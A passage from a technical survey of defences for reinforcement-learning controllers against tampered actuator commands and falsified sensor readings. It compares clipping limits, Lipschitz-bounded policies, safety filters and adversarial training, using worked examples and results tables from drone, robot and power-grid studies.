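Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's next action. The policy then learns to increase a weighted mixture of this estimate and the ordinary one, which assumes no attack. The table compares agents based on TD3, a standard training algorithm. The value of ε is 0.15 for Ant, a four-legged robot, and 0.2 for the other robots. Each cell gives the return with no attack, then the return under the strongest attack.

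| Simulated robot | Ordinary TD3 | Tessler and colleagues' methods | Optimal-adversary-aware TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 → 719 | 705 → 56 | 6,228 → 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 → 740 | 2,616 → 1,070 | 4,725 → 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 → 621 | 2,865 → 806 | 3,618 → 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 → 2,941 | 1,461 → 676 | 12,088 → 3,228 |

The newer method had the best results throughout, but the strongest attack still removed between 54% and 75% of its return. In Walker2d and HalfCheetah, its advantage over ordinary TD3 under that attack was about the size of the statistical uncertainty or smaller. It did much better against a less far-sighted attack, keeping 85% of its return in Walker2d, compared with 49% for ordinary TD3. Training for the same number of steps took 5.4 hours instead of 1.9.

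On Ant and HalfCheetah, an ordinary agent under the strongest attack did better than agents trained with Tessler and colleagues' methods did under no attack. This conflicts with their finding that robust training usually improves performance without an attack. They used a different training algorithm, DDPG, and tuned their settings on Hopper, which may explain some of the difference.

### Repairing commands on the way to the motors

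Adversarial training changes only the policy, so tampered commands still reach the motors. Salehi and Pattabiraman's system, ASGARD, adds a monitor that replaces each command with an estimate of what the policy originally issued. In the first stage of training, a network compresses the drone's state and details of the attack, such as which command it targets and how large the bias is, into 15 numbers. The policy uses these numbers to choose commands. The monitor estimates the original command from the same numbers, the command it receives and a prediction of the drone's next state.

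A drone in flight has no such information about an attack, so in the second stage another network learns to produce the same 15 numbers from the drone's recent movements and commands. Salehi and Pattabiraman compared the resulting system with an ordinary learned controller and with ARMOR, a controller designed to withstand false sensor readings. Neither of those two controllers can correct a command after the policy has issued it.

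| Command attacked | Largest bias | Missions completed: ordinary controller | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | ±4 | 18% | 25% | 95% |
| Roll | ±1 | 19% | 23% | 94% |
| Thrust | ±5 | 61% | 68% | 97% |
| Gain | ±15 | 64% | 85% | 94% |
| All four | ±1 each | 0% | 0% | 67% |

ASGARD completed an average of 95% of missions without a crash when a single command was attacked, compared with about 40% for the ordinary controller and 50% for ARMOR. When all four commands were attacked, ASGARD crashed in 10% of missions, while the other two crashed every time. ASGARD also handled some attacks it had not been trained on. After training only on pitch attacks, it completed an average of 77% of missions under attacks on the other three commands. After training only on gain attacks, it averaged 74%, although it completed only 44% under pitch attacks. All these results come from simulations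 of one type of drone.

A simpler repair might work just as well. The monitor receives the same 15 numbers that the policy uses to choose its commands, so a second copy of the policy, placed next to the monitor in read-only memory, could recalculate the original command and ignore the tampered one. The experiment shows that correcting commands helps, but not that a learned monitor is the best way to do it.

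Salehi and Pattabiraman did not test clipping either. They mention fixed boundaries for unsafe actions only when discussing earlier research. They object that designers must identify unsafe regions in advance, and that the boundaries are not designed for tampering after the policy has acted. The second objection would not apply to a clip placed where the monitor is. They also do not give the permitted range for each command, so readers cannot work out from the sizes of the biases alone how many tampered commands a clip would have changed.

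Even so, clipping alone would probably not have been enough. The most damaging attack added at most 1 to each of the four commands for no more than 60 seconds, while the attack on gain alone added up to 15 for up to 150 seconds. Small biases on several commands are less likely to cross a limit than one large bias. Gradual attacks are also hard to stop by clipping. When the bias on the roll command built up slowly, ARMOR crashed in every mission, while ASGARD completed them all.

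How much harm a small bias can do depends partly on whether the equipment is stable on its own. In the earlier example of a heated room, x[k+1] = 0.9x[k] + u[k], suppose the policy tries to keep x at zero by setting u = −0.4x. If an attacker adds a constant bias δ to each command, the room follows

x[k+1] = 0.5x[k] + δ

and settles at 2δ. With a bias of 0.2, it ends up 0.4 degrees too warm, far from the danger line at 5. A clip at ±0.49 never acts, because the tampered command is never larger than 0.2. The policy still receives the true temperature and corrects most of the error. Without those corrections, the room would settle at 10δ, or 2 degrees too warm, which is still safe.

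Most drones lack this natural stability, so limits wide enough for normal flight can still let an attacker crash one. A drone therefore needs something that removes the bias, or a protected local controller. A clip could still be useful after a monitor like ASGARD's, because it would limit the damage if the monitor produced a badly wrong command. Researchers could measure how much each part contributes by flying the same simulated missions with the monitor alone, the clip alone and both together. They could set the clip's limits from the range of commands recorded on flights without an attack.

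## When the attacker falsifies the readings

In an observation attack, the policy π works as designed but receives s + d instead of the true state s, where d is the error in the readings. The equipment then carries out π(s + d), although the right action was π(s).

In the heated room example, x[k+1] = 0.9x[k] + u[k], danger begins at x = 5, and the policy sets u = −0.4x. If the thermometer reads 10 degrees too low, the policy heats a room that needs no heat, and the temperature settles at x = 8. With heating clipped to 0.49 per step, x never passes 4.9. No other false readings can push x higher than that, because the guarantee from control theory holds wherever the attacker enters the system.

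The room still ends up almost 5 degrees too warm. The clip receives only the command, so it cannot detect that heating at 0.49, which would be right in a cold room, is wrong in a warm one. It limits the harm from each step but still passes on every wrong action within the range.

### Limiting how sharply a policy reacts

A designer can also make the policy less sensitive to its readings. A policy has a Lipschitz bound of L if, for any two observations s₁ and s₂,

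‖π(s₁) − π(s₂)‖ ≤ L‖s₁ − s₂‖

A reading error of size e can then change the action by at most L·e. If a clip also confines a command to a range of width w, that command changes by at most

min(L·e, w)

Both limits hold at once because clipping two numbers to the same range never moves them further apart. In the room, the Lipschitz constant L is 0.4 and the range from −0.49 to 0.49 has a width of 0.98. An error of 1 degree changes the command by at most 0.4. Above 2.45 degrees, the range is the tighter limit, and even an error of 100 degrees changes the command by at most 0.98. The Lipschitz bound therefore helps only if the attacker keeps the errors below 2.45 degrees, for example to avoid setting off an alarm.

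A less sensitive policy also reacts less to real changes. Suppose the policy were u = −0.1x. A thermometer that read 1 degree too low would leave the room 0.5 degrees too warm, compared with 0.8 under the original policy. But if sunlight added 0.2 degrees at each step, the less sensitive policy would leave the room 1 degree too warm, compared with 0.4.

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) tested Lipschitz-bounded policies on two standard problems. In the first, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright and balance it, using a torque between −1 and 1 newton-metres. An ordinary network learned to switch abruptly between directions, so a tiny reading error could reverse the torque. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 4 switched more gradually and did almost as well without an attack, with a reward of −157 compared with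 −153 for the ordinary network (closer to zero is better).

Under an attack of size 0.11, a bound of 4 allows the torque to change by at most 0.44, within a range of width 2. The bounded policy kept the pendulum upright with small oscillations, while the ordinary one could not. The result was similar when the readings arrived a tenth of a second late. Policies with a bound of 3 performed worse because the bound was too tight.

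The second problem was the video game Pong, in which the policy receives images of the screen. The score is the difference in goals, up to 21. The last column gives the smallest change to the image, measured by the L2 norm, that made the policy lose.

| Network | Lipschitz bound | Score with no attack | Smallest winning attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | −18.7 | Lost without an attack |
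| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Sandwich layers | 5 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich layers | 10 | 19.5 | Over 200 |
| Sandwich layers | 100 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

Spectral normalisation bounds each layer of the network separately and multiplies the bounds. The product usually overestimates how sensitive the whole network is, so the method forces the network to be much less responsive than the chosen bound requires. Sandwich layers, a newer design, use a tighter estimate and so allow a wider range of policies to be learned. With a bound of 10, they made the smallest winning attack at least ten times larger and lowered the score by only 0.6.

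The formula for a single command does not cover Pong, because the paddle has only a few possible moves. The bound limits how far the network's rating of each move can change. If two moves have nearly equal ratings, a small change can still reverse which one is rated higher. The same applies to a voltage controller that switches a capacitor on or off.

Researchers have since applied Lipschitz bounds to other kinds of policy. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) uses them to protect policies learned by imitation against errors in their observations. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier work on humanoid robots used them mainly to reduce oscillations. *STA* (2026) applies the inequality to driving policies when an attacker delays the data from one sensor. The error e is then the change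 in that sensor's reading during the delay. A 0.1-second delay makes a position reading wrong by 3 metres if the car is moving at 30 metres per second, but causes no error if the car is parked.

### Safety filters

A fixed limit has to be safe in every state the equipment might reach, so most of the time it is stricter than necessary. A safety filter works out which commands are safe in the current state and replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Many filters use a control barrier function, which measures the distance to danger and may shrink by only a set fraction at each step. For the room, that distance is 5 − x. If it may at most halve, the rule is

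5 − x[k+1] ≥ 0.5(5 − x[k])

Substituting the room's equation gives

u[k] ≤ 2.5 − 0.4x[k]

The filter allows heating of up to 2.5 at x = 0, about five times the fixed limit of 0.49. It allows up to 0.9 at x = 4 and 0.5 at x = 5. A filter can also protect equipment that is unstable on its own, which no fixed limit can do. If the 0.9 in the room's equation were 1.1, the same rule would require cooling of at least 0.5 at x = 5.

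If false readings produce a wrong estimate of the state, a filter can pass dangerous commands and block safe ones. A fixed limit after the filter would still slow the attack and leave more time to notice it.

A limit that is too tight can leave the filter without any safe command. In *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, Fikri (2026) derives a test for whether a safe command exists within the actuator's limits. In simulations of a two-wheeled balancing robot, the filter kept the robot safe under all 16 combinations of modelling errors. It needed up to 1.173 newton-metres of torque, just under the motor's limit of 1.18. Fikri assumes that the filter receives the exact state, so the result does not cover false readings.

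An earlier design switched to a backup policy when a trained detector classified the current state as unsafe. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reported that this design prevented between 82.6% and 100% of failures, depending on the simulated robot, vehicle or aircraft. The attacks moved the equipment itself into a slightly different state, so the detector and the backup policy still had accurate information. They would not have it if an attacker changed only the readings.

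### Filters that allow for false readings

A filter can add a margin for errors in its estimate. If the room's estimated temperature x̂ may be wrong by up to E degrees, the filter assumes the warmest possibility:

u ≤ 2.5 − 0.4(x̂ + E)

The margin has to cover the worst error an attacker can cause, but a very large margin interferes with normal operation. When the estimate is zero, meaning the room appears to be at the right temperature, the filter allows heating of up to 2.1 with E = 1 but requires cooling of at least 1.5 with E = 10.

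Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, calculated how large the margin has to be if an attacker can replace every reading but wants to avoid detection. An alarm sounds when a reading differs too much from its predicted value. In their example, the estimate could be wrong by up to 1.22 in normal operation and by up to 19.37 during an undetected attack. About 5 of that 19.37 comes from ordinary disturbances, which the system cannot correct for without genuine readings. In simulation, the filter kept the system safe under attack with a margin of 19.37, but not with a margin of 1.22.

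A more sensitive alarm reduces the margin needed but may sound when nothing is wrong. Stafström and colleagues found that designers could often lower the threshold by a quarter without many more false alarms. In their example, that would reduce the worst error only to about 15.8. Designers can also make the estimate depend less on the readings, but this usually makes it less accurate in normal operation. If the equipment is unstable on its own, no margin is large enough, because an attacker can make the error grow indefinitely without setting off the alarm. Such equipment again needs a protected local controller with readings the attacker cannot change.

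Smaller margins are possible if some sensors are known to be accurate, even when nobody knows which. Suppose the attacker has falsified at most one of the room's thermometer readings. If three thermometers read 4, 4 and 0, the true temperature must be 4. If there are only two, reading 4 and 0, either could be right, so the filter has to choose a command that is safe in both cases, which limits heating to at most 0.9.

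*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to systems with many sensors. Checking every possible group of honest sensors soon takes too long, since 11 sensors, 5 of which may give false readings, already produce 462 groups. The paper's faster method splits the system into simpler parts and combines the worst case for each part, even if those cases could not occur together.

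In a simulation with 5 false sensors out of 11, the system left the safe region under the original controller but stayed inside with either the exhaustive filter or the faster one. The faster filter kept the system further from the boundary and changed the commands more. The simulation had no measurement noise, and every state variable had its own actuator, so a safe command always existed. Equipment with fewer actuators, or with tight limits on them, may not always have a safe command.

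*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) added an allowance for noise and tested the approach on a drone. The drone had to stay inside a square virtual fence, 12 metres wide in simulation and 6 metres wide in real flights. It received two readings of its position and two of its velocity in each of two directions, eight in all, and the attacker could falsify one. An ordinary safety filter let the drone cross the fence when the attacker held a position reading constant or scaled it down. In the real flights, the drone also crossed when the attacker shifted a position reading by a constant 1.5 metres. The new filter brought the drone back inside and kept it there in every case.

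These flights were an easier test than a real attack would be. The two sets of measurements came from the same source and were identical until the attacker changed one, so there were no ordinary differences between them that could mask a false value. Spoofing a GPS receiver would probably falsify several of the eight measurements at once, which is more than the filter allows for. When the filter finds no command that is safe for every plausible state, it commands the drone to stop. This works for a drone that can hover, but an aeroplane would need a different fallback.

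### Agents trained to avoid violations

Safe reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a threshold. *Vulnerability Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such policies stay safe when an attacker changes each number in the observation by up to a budget ε. The attacker cannot access the policy's network and learns from recordings of normal behaviour. The simulated car and drone tasks last up to 300 steps, and each step in which the vehicle breaks a safety rule, such as a speed limit or a boundary, adds 1 to the cost.

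In CarRun, where a car drives a straight course, an attack with ε = 0.20 raised the undefended car's cost from 0.10 to 257. In MetaDrive, a separate driving simulation, the strongest attack raised the cost from 0.01 to 11.93 but lowered the reward only from 256.5 to 246.7, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have noticed little. With ε = 0.1, the attack also drove a small physical robot off an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs. The robot never left the track in 20 runs without an attack or in 5 runs with random changes of the same size.

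Fan, Jiang and colleagues then attacked six kinds of defended policy. Three were trained with attacks or random noise, and three with a penalty for changing their actions when the readings changed slightly. This penalty serves the same purpose as a Lipschitz bound but does not guarantee one. The table gives the average safety cost at ε = 0.10 on three tasks, including DroneRun, the drone version of CarRun.

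| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| With reward-increasing attacks | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| With cost-increasing attacks | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| With random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| With a penalty, version "kl" | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| With a penalty, version "klmc" | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| With a penalty, version "klmr" | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

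Only the penalty reduced the cost in every task with a result. Its "klmc" version resisted attack best, and on CarCircle even an attacker with access to the policy's network raised the cost only to 7.5. On DroneRun, the policies trained with attacks or noise did worse than the undefended policy. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, so another training run might give different results.

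The penalty also made the policies worse at their tasks. On DroneRun, the return without an attack fell from 1,137 to 553. The "klmr" policy's return there was near zero, so it was left out of the comparison.

Some CarRun agents did well instead because they drove more slowly, which kept them further from the speed limit. They had trained with a different safe-learning algorithm, FOCOPS.

| CarRun agents | Return with no attack | Cost at ε = 0.10 | Cost at ε = 0.20 |
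|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 853 | 58.5 | 257 |
| Slower | 721–794 | 0 | 29–68 |

The slower agents gave up 7% to 15% of their return and incurred no safety cost at budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker could use their networks to design the attack. This suggests that distance from the danger line can protect a policy that still reacts to false readings. Capping the throttle might have a similar effect, but it would not stop the car from steering out of its corridor.

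However, the zeros may be partly due to a weak attack. The attacker has to work out the safety rules from recordings, which is difficult on CarRun because cars rarely break the rules. In another test at ε = 0.10, an ordinary CarRun agent also had a cost of 0 when the attacker learned from that agent's own recordings, but the cost rose to 129.8 when the attacker learned from a different agent's recordings. Fan, Jiang and colleagues do not report the same test for the slower agents.

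### A voltage controller trained on false readings

Training with attacks worked much better in Chung and Zhang's March 2026 simulation of voltage control. They used the IEEE 123-bus feeder with 20 solar installations and let the attacker change each voltage reading by up to 0.1 per unit. That is the full width of the normal band, so a bus at the lower limit of 0.95 could appear to be at the upper limit of 1.05.

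The agent chose settings for inverters, capacitors, regulators and batteries once an hour. It trained for 9,000 simulated days, and from day 1,000 onwards each day had a 50% chance of including false readings. Chung and Zhang trained one agent against a one-step attack, which uses the network's gradient once to choose how to alter the readings, and another against a 20-step attack, which refines the changes repeatedly. They tested each agent for 50 days on load profiles kept out of training.

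| Agent | Violations with no attack | One-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Trained against the one-step attack | Not reported | 0 | 257 |
| Trained against the 20-step attack | Not reported | 0 | 0 |

The 20-step attack caused more violations than the one-step attack, although it made smaller changes overall. It altered 44% of the readings by the maximum amount, while the one-step attack altered 92% by that amount. An agent trained only against the one-step attack was still partly vulnerable to the 20-step attack.

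As in Kumar and Ravikumar's clipping experiment, the defended agents had fewer violations under attack than the ordinary agent had without an attack. Training with false readings must therefore have improved the controller in ways besides resisting attacks. The ordinary agent learned more slowly and finished training with the lowest reward, so a better-trained one might have had far fewer than 650 violations to begin with. Without an attack, the defended agents also earned slightly better rewards, −6.88 and −6.73 compared with the ordinary agent's −7.11.

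The attacks in the final test had the same budget as those in training, so the agents never encountered larger errors and might respond badly to them. A narrower range of tap positions would limit how far those responses could move the voltage, but Chung and Zhang let their regulators use the full range of 10% in either direction.

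## What limits cost when nobody is attacking

A limit applies to every command, whoever issues it, so it restricts the operator as much as an attacker. The effect on normal operation depends on how hard the equipment usually has to work and how well the designer chose the limit. Limits can leave a room permanently too warm or make a drone fly badly, although some learned controllers perform better with a narrower range of commands.

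### Limits and disturbances

Suppose sunlight warms the room in the earlier example by 0.3 degrees at each step:

x[k+1] = 0.9x[k] + u[k] + 0.3, with |u[k]| ≤ ū

Danger still begins at x = 5. An attacker who heats at full strength drives the room towards 10(ū + 0.3), so ū now has to be below 0.2, compared with 0.5 without the sunlight. The controller needs cooling of 0.3 to hold the room at zero. With less than 0.2 available, the room stays at least 10(0.3 − 0.2) = 1 degree too warm, even if nobody attacks.

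If the sunlight adds 0.7 degrees, no value of ū is safe, because an attacker only has to switch the equipment off for the room to warm to 7.

Part of this cost comes from setting the same limit on heating and cooling. If the sunlight is always 0.3, the designer can instead permit commands from just above −0.8 to just below 0.2. The room then stays between −5 and 5 under any attack, and the controller can still use the −0.3 it needs. For sunlight of 0.7, a range from −1.2 to −0.2 has the same effect by forcing the equipment to cool at all times.

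Shifting the range works less well when the disturbance changes. The highest temperature an attacker can cause is 10 times the sum of the highest permitted command and the largest disturbance, and the lowest is 10 times the sum of the two minimums. If danger begins 5 degrees from zero in either direction, these extremes must be less than 10 degrees apart, so

width of the command range + width of the disturbance range < 1

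To cancel every disturbance, the command range has to be at least as wide as the disturbance range. It can be that wide and still be safe only if the disturbance range is less than 0.5 wide. If the disturbance varies from −0.3 to 0.3, the widest safe command range is −0.2 to 0.2, and an error of 1 degree is unavoidable when the disturbance is at either extreme. If it varies from −0.7 to 0.7, no fixed command range is safe.

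*Actuation attacks on constrained linear systems* (2019) treats the conflict more generally. It divides an actuator's range between the controller and the attacker so that their combined command never exceeds the physical limit. It derives conditions under which no controller can keep the system in its target region. These conditions depend on how stable the equipment is on its own and on the sizes and shapes of the sets of permitted commands and states.

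The room without sunlight gives a simple version. Let U be the actuator's limit in each direction and s the attacker's share of it. The hardest moment for the controller comes when the room is at 5 degrees. The controller cools with (1 − s)U, the attacker heats with sU, and the temperature stays at or below 5 only if

0.9 × 5 + sU − (1 − s)U ≤ 5

The table gives the largest share the attacker can have before the controller loses, for the original room and for the unstable version, in which 1.1 replaces 0.9.

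| Actuator limit U | Stable room | Unstable room |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 37.5% |

A tighter limit helps the defender in the stable room but helps the attacker in the unstable one, because there the controller needs strong commands just to keep the temperature stable.

### Keeping the states that operators need

Methods for calculating safe limits start from a list of dangers, and adding a danger can tighten the limits. When Kafash and colleagues added a second dangerous region to their two-actuator example, the limits fell from 2.75 and 2.27 to 1.33 and 0.87. Their calculation is designed to keep the limits loose, but it does not check whether the equipment can still perform its task.

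*Constraining Attackers and Enabling Operators via Actuation Limits* (2018) adds that requirement. Limits may put states needed for normal operation out of reach, so the paper designs them to keep those states reachable and the dangerous ones unreachable. These two goals need different kinds of proof. An ellipsoid that contains the reachable set can show that dangerous states are unreachable, but it cannot show that a needed state is reachable, because it may also contain unreachable states.

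The choice of limits determines which water levels the operator can hold in the four-tank system that Giraldo and colleagues simulated. The published measurements imply that holding both lower tanks at a level of h centimetres takes about 2.47√h volts on the first pump and about 0.93√h volts on the second. The original pumps could hold the two tanks at any equal level up to the 20 cm rim. The calculated limits, 7.12 to 10.08 volts for the first pump and 1.55 to 4.85 volts for the second, narrow that range to between about 8.3 and 16.6 cm.

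Other limits would prevent overflow just as well and restrict the operator much less. Suppose the first pump may use up to 11 volts and the second up to 4.1, with no lower limits. If an attacker runs both pumps at these limits, the fullest tank settles at about 19.7 cm and nothing overflows. The operator can hold both lower tanks at any equal level up to about 19.4 cm. These limits remove voltages the operator rarely needs from the second pump's range and give the first pump a wider range. An operator who wanted very different levels in the two tanks might prefer different limits.

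### Slower responses

Tighter limits also slow a system's recovery from an ordinary disturbance. If the room is 4 degrees too warm and there is no sunlight, a controller with a limit of 2 can bring it back to its target temperature in two steps. This takes six steps with a limit of 0.49 and eleven with a limit of 0.2.

Giraldo and colleagues acknowledge that limits may make a system "sluggish". They say this was not a problem for their water tanks or vehicles but might rule out limits for systems that need fast responses. Their experiments concentrate on attacks, and they give no figures comparing the normal performance of the tanks or vehicles with and without the limits.

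*A Framework for Analyzing the Impact of Actuation Limits on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bohon, 2020) proposes two scores for each set of limits, one for how well it withstands a collection of attacks and one for how closely normal performance matches that of the unlimited system. On a simulated ship autopilot, very loose limits preserved performance but did little against attacks. Very tight limits scored badly on both measures because they prevented manoeuvres the ship needed. Combined schemes that restricted the ship only in high-risk states had the best overall scores.

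### Limits that tighten when needed

Giraldo and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid the drawbacks of keeping limits tight all the time. One is to tighten them only after an alarm. Suppose the room's limit is normally 1 and falls to 0.49 when a detector detects an attack. An attacker who starts from zero needs seven steps to reach the danger line, so the detector has six steps to respond. If the normal limit is 2, the controller can correct disturbances faster, but the attacker needs only three steps and the detector has only two. A stealthy attacker may never set off the alarm.

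The alarm is also a new target for attackers. Giraldo and colleagues point out that adjustable limits may replace a simple physical restriction with software, which an attacker could compromise. They suggest instead installing a second set of actuators that the detector switches on with an analogue signal. This removes some of the software, but the detector and its signal still need protection.

An attacker can also cause harm without changing any commands, by triggering a false alarm when sunlight is strong. An emergency limit just below 0.2 protects the room when sunlight adds 0.3 degrees per step. If sunlight adds 0.7 degrees, the same limit allows too little cooling, and the room passes 5 degrees.

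The other suggestion is to tighten the limits as the system approaches danger, which resembles Bohon's most successful schemes. A safety filter does this continuously, so it interferes little with normal operation, but it relies on the thermometer being correct. Suppose the room is at 4.9 degrees and an attacker makes the thermometer read 0. Under the rule used earlier, u ≤ 2.5 − 0.4x, the filter permits heating of 2.5 and the room jumps to 6.9. With a fixed limit of 0.49, the room would have stayed at 4.9, whatever the thermometer read.

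### Adding a limit to a finished policy

During training, a policy learns how the equipment responds to its commands. If an engineer adds a limit afterwards, that response changes. The policy may keep issuing commands that the limit blocks, and plans that relied on a strong correction may fail.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this effect on a small drone that had to fly a figure-eight. They used a safety filter that predicts the drone's motion over the next 20 steps and changes a command only as much as needed to keep the drone within its constraints. In simulation, the highest possible return was 250. The constraints were slightly tighter than the path, so no controller could both obey them and follow the path perfectly.

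| How they trained the policy | Return without the filter | Return with the filter | Abruptness of commands with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter and no penalty | 222.1 | 200.2 | 16.4 |
| No filter, small penalty for violations | 222.2 | 210.3 | 4.7 |
| Filter, moderate penalty for corrections | 31.2 | 214.1 | 7.5 |
| Filter, larger penalty for corrections | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |

Adding the filter to the first policy reduced its return by 10% and made its flight jerky, because the policy repeatedly chose actions that would break the constraints and the filter blocked them. Training with the filter recovered nearly two-thirds of the lost return. Results varied by about 14 to 17 points between training runs and starting positions, so the differences in this simulation are modest.

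The effect was clearer on a real drone, where the maximum return was 375. The policy trained with neither the filter nor a penalty for constraint violations scored 263.5. Adding only the penalty raised the score to 311.7, while the best policy trained with the filter scored 316.1. Teaching the policy to respect the constraints therefore brought over 90% of the improvement, even without the filter in training.

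Policies can also come to depend on a filter. The policy with the best filtered return in simulation scored only 31.2 when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter. An attacker who disabled the filter would therefore leave the drone hardly able to follow its path. A larger penalty for corrections mostly prevented this dependence and lowered the filtered return by less than 2%.

These results come from a filter that accounts for the drone's state. A fixed clip blocks some safe commands, so adding one to an already trained policy could reduce performance more than this filter does. Kumar and Ravikumar do not say in their published description whether they trained their voltage controller with the clip or added it afterwards, and the two approaches could perform quite differently without an attack.

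### Training within the limits

A policy trained with the limit from the start can learn to work with it, but clipping hides some of the information that the policy learns from. Suppose the room's heating limit is 0.49 and an untrained policy outputs 3. Commands of 2.9 or 2 would also be clipped to 0.49, so the training algorithm has no evidence that it should lower the command. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

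The shape of the limit determines how much information about the policy's action is lost. If one command in a vector exceeds its range, clipping removes the information about that command and keeps the rest. If every command exceeds its range, clipping moves the action to a corner of the box of allowed actions, and small changes to the commands have no effect. Projection onto a ball loses only the vector's length. A small change in the vector's direction still changes what the equipment does, so the policy can keep learning which direction to choose.

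Designers can treat the limit as part of the equipment, in which case the algorithm has to learn its effect from experience, or build it into the policy, in which case the algorithm can calculate its effect directly. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same best achievable performance. For algorithms such as A2C, which Kumar and Ravikumar used, the two designs also produce identical updates at every training step, though the proof covers only a particular form of A2C.

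The designs differ for policies that always give the same action in the same state. When the limit is part of the equipment, an accurate critic rates all commands beyond the limit equally, so the policy has no slope to follow. Small errors in the critic can help because they may leave such a slope. When the limit is inside the policy, the slope is lost in the calculation itself, however accurate the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues found in their experiments that aliasing did more harm in this second design.

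A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the limit changes a command:

penalty = w‖u − u_safe‖²

Here u is the command the policy issued, u_safe is the command after the limit, and w sets the strength of the penalty. A command of 3 now incurs a larger penalty than a command of 2, so training pushes the policy back towards the permitted range. With suitable remedies, building the limit into the policy worked as well as, and sometimes better than, treating it as part of the equipment. The weight still has to be chosen carefully, because raising it from 1 to 100 in the drone simulation reduced the filtered return from 214.1 to 202.4.

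Policies that choose actions at random from a Gaussian distribution have a further problem, which Fujita and Maeda address in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*. After trying an action u in state s, a standard algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

Q(s, u) ∇ log π(u | s)

where Q(s, u) is the estimated future reward and ∇ log π(u | s) is the change in θ that would make u more probable. Clipping gives every action beyond the limit the same Q, but the second factor still varies from one action to another. This variation adds noise to training without adding information.

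If a Gaussian policy has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and an upper limit of 1, samples of 1.1 and 3 both reach the equipment as 1 and earn the same reward. The standard method still gives them weights of 1.1 and 3 when it updates the mean, so the second sample moves the mean almost three times as far. Fujita and Maeda replace the probability of each sample above the limit with the total probability of exceeding the limit, which gives both samples a weight of about 1.53. They prove that this reduces the variance of the updates without changing their average.

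They tested the change on ten simulated control tasks, with 50 training runs for each combination of task and method. Their results table shows significant improvements on seven tasks with PPO and four with TRPO, a related algorithm, although the paper's text gives the counts as three and seven. The largest gains in longer training were on a simulated humanoid, where the average return during training rose by 17% with PPO and 22% with TRPO. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) later extended the method to more kinds of policy and proved a stronger reduction in variance.

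The correction's benefit nearly disappeared when the policy's samples rarely exceeded the limits. A defensive limit is tighter than the equipment's own range, so a policy will exceed it more often, at least early in training. Anyone who trains a controller within a defensive limit therefore has more to gain from the correction than researchers who use the standard ranges.

Training within limits need not reduce performance permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained under a suitable safety filter can still reach the best performance available to any policy that obeys the constraints. This result offers less reassurance about a fixed clip, which can block safe commands. For example, when the room is 3 degrees too cold, heating of 1 is safe, but a fixed limit of 0.49 forbids it. Training cannot recover the performance that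 depends on such commands.

### When a smaller range helps

In theory, the best policy with a wide action range is at least as good as the best one with a narrow range, but a training algorithm may not find it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Action Space*, give several reasons why a wide range makes learning harder. Policy networks usually output numbers between −1 and 1, which are then scaled to the actuator's range, so a wider range magnifies both the random variation used for exploration and any errors in the output. A wider range also spreads the training data over many poor actions, so the critic learns less about the good ones. An inaccurate critic then makes the policy worse, and the worse policy generates more poor data for training the critic.

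Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated power networks with 33, 69 and 118 buses, where the controller sets the reactive power of inverters and similar devices. A conventional optimisation program first calculates an action from a network model with deliberately inaccurate line data. The learned policy then adds a correction. They varied the maximum size of this correction from zero to the full action range.

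Corrections limited to 30%, 50% and 20% of the full range worked best on the three networks. Smaller ranges prevented the policy from reaching the best action, and larger ones made that action harder to find. Compared with a policy that learned the whole action, the limited correction reduced the distance from an ideal controller by a factor of at least 3.6 on the two smaller networks and 29 on the largest. Liu and colleagues did not repeat these experiments with different random seeds, because they had found that the seed hardly affected the results.

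Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control*, separated the benefit of learning a correction from the benefit of limiting it to half the full range. The table shows how much of the learned controller's shortfall from the ideal each step removed.

| Network | Learning a correction | Also limiting its size | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
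| 33 buses | 28% | 16% | 44% |
| 69 buses | 15% | 34% | 50% |
| 118 buses | 55% | 20% | 75% |

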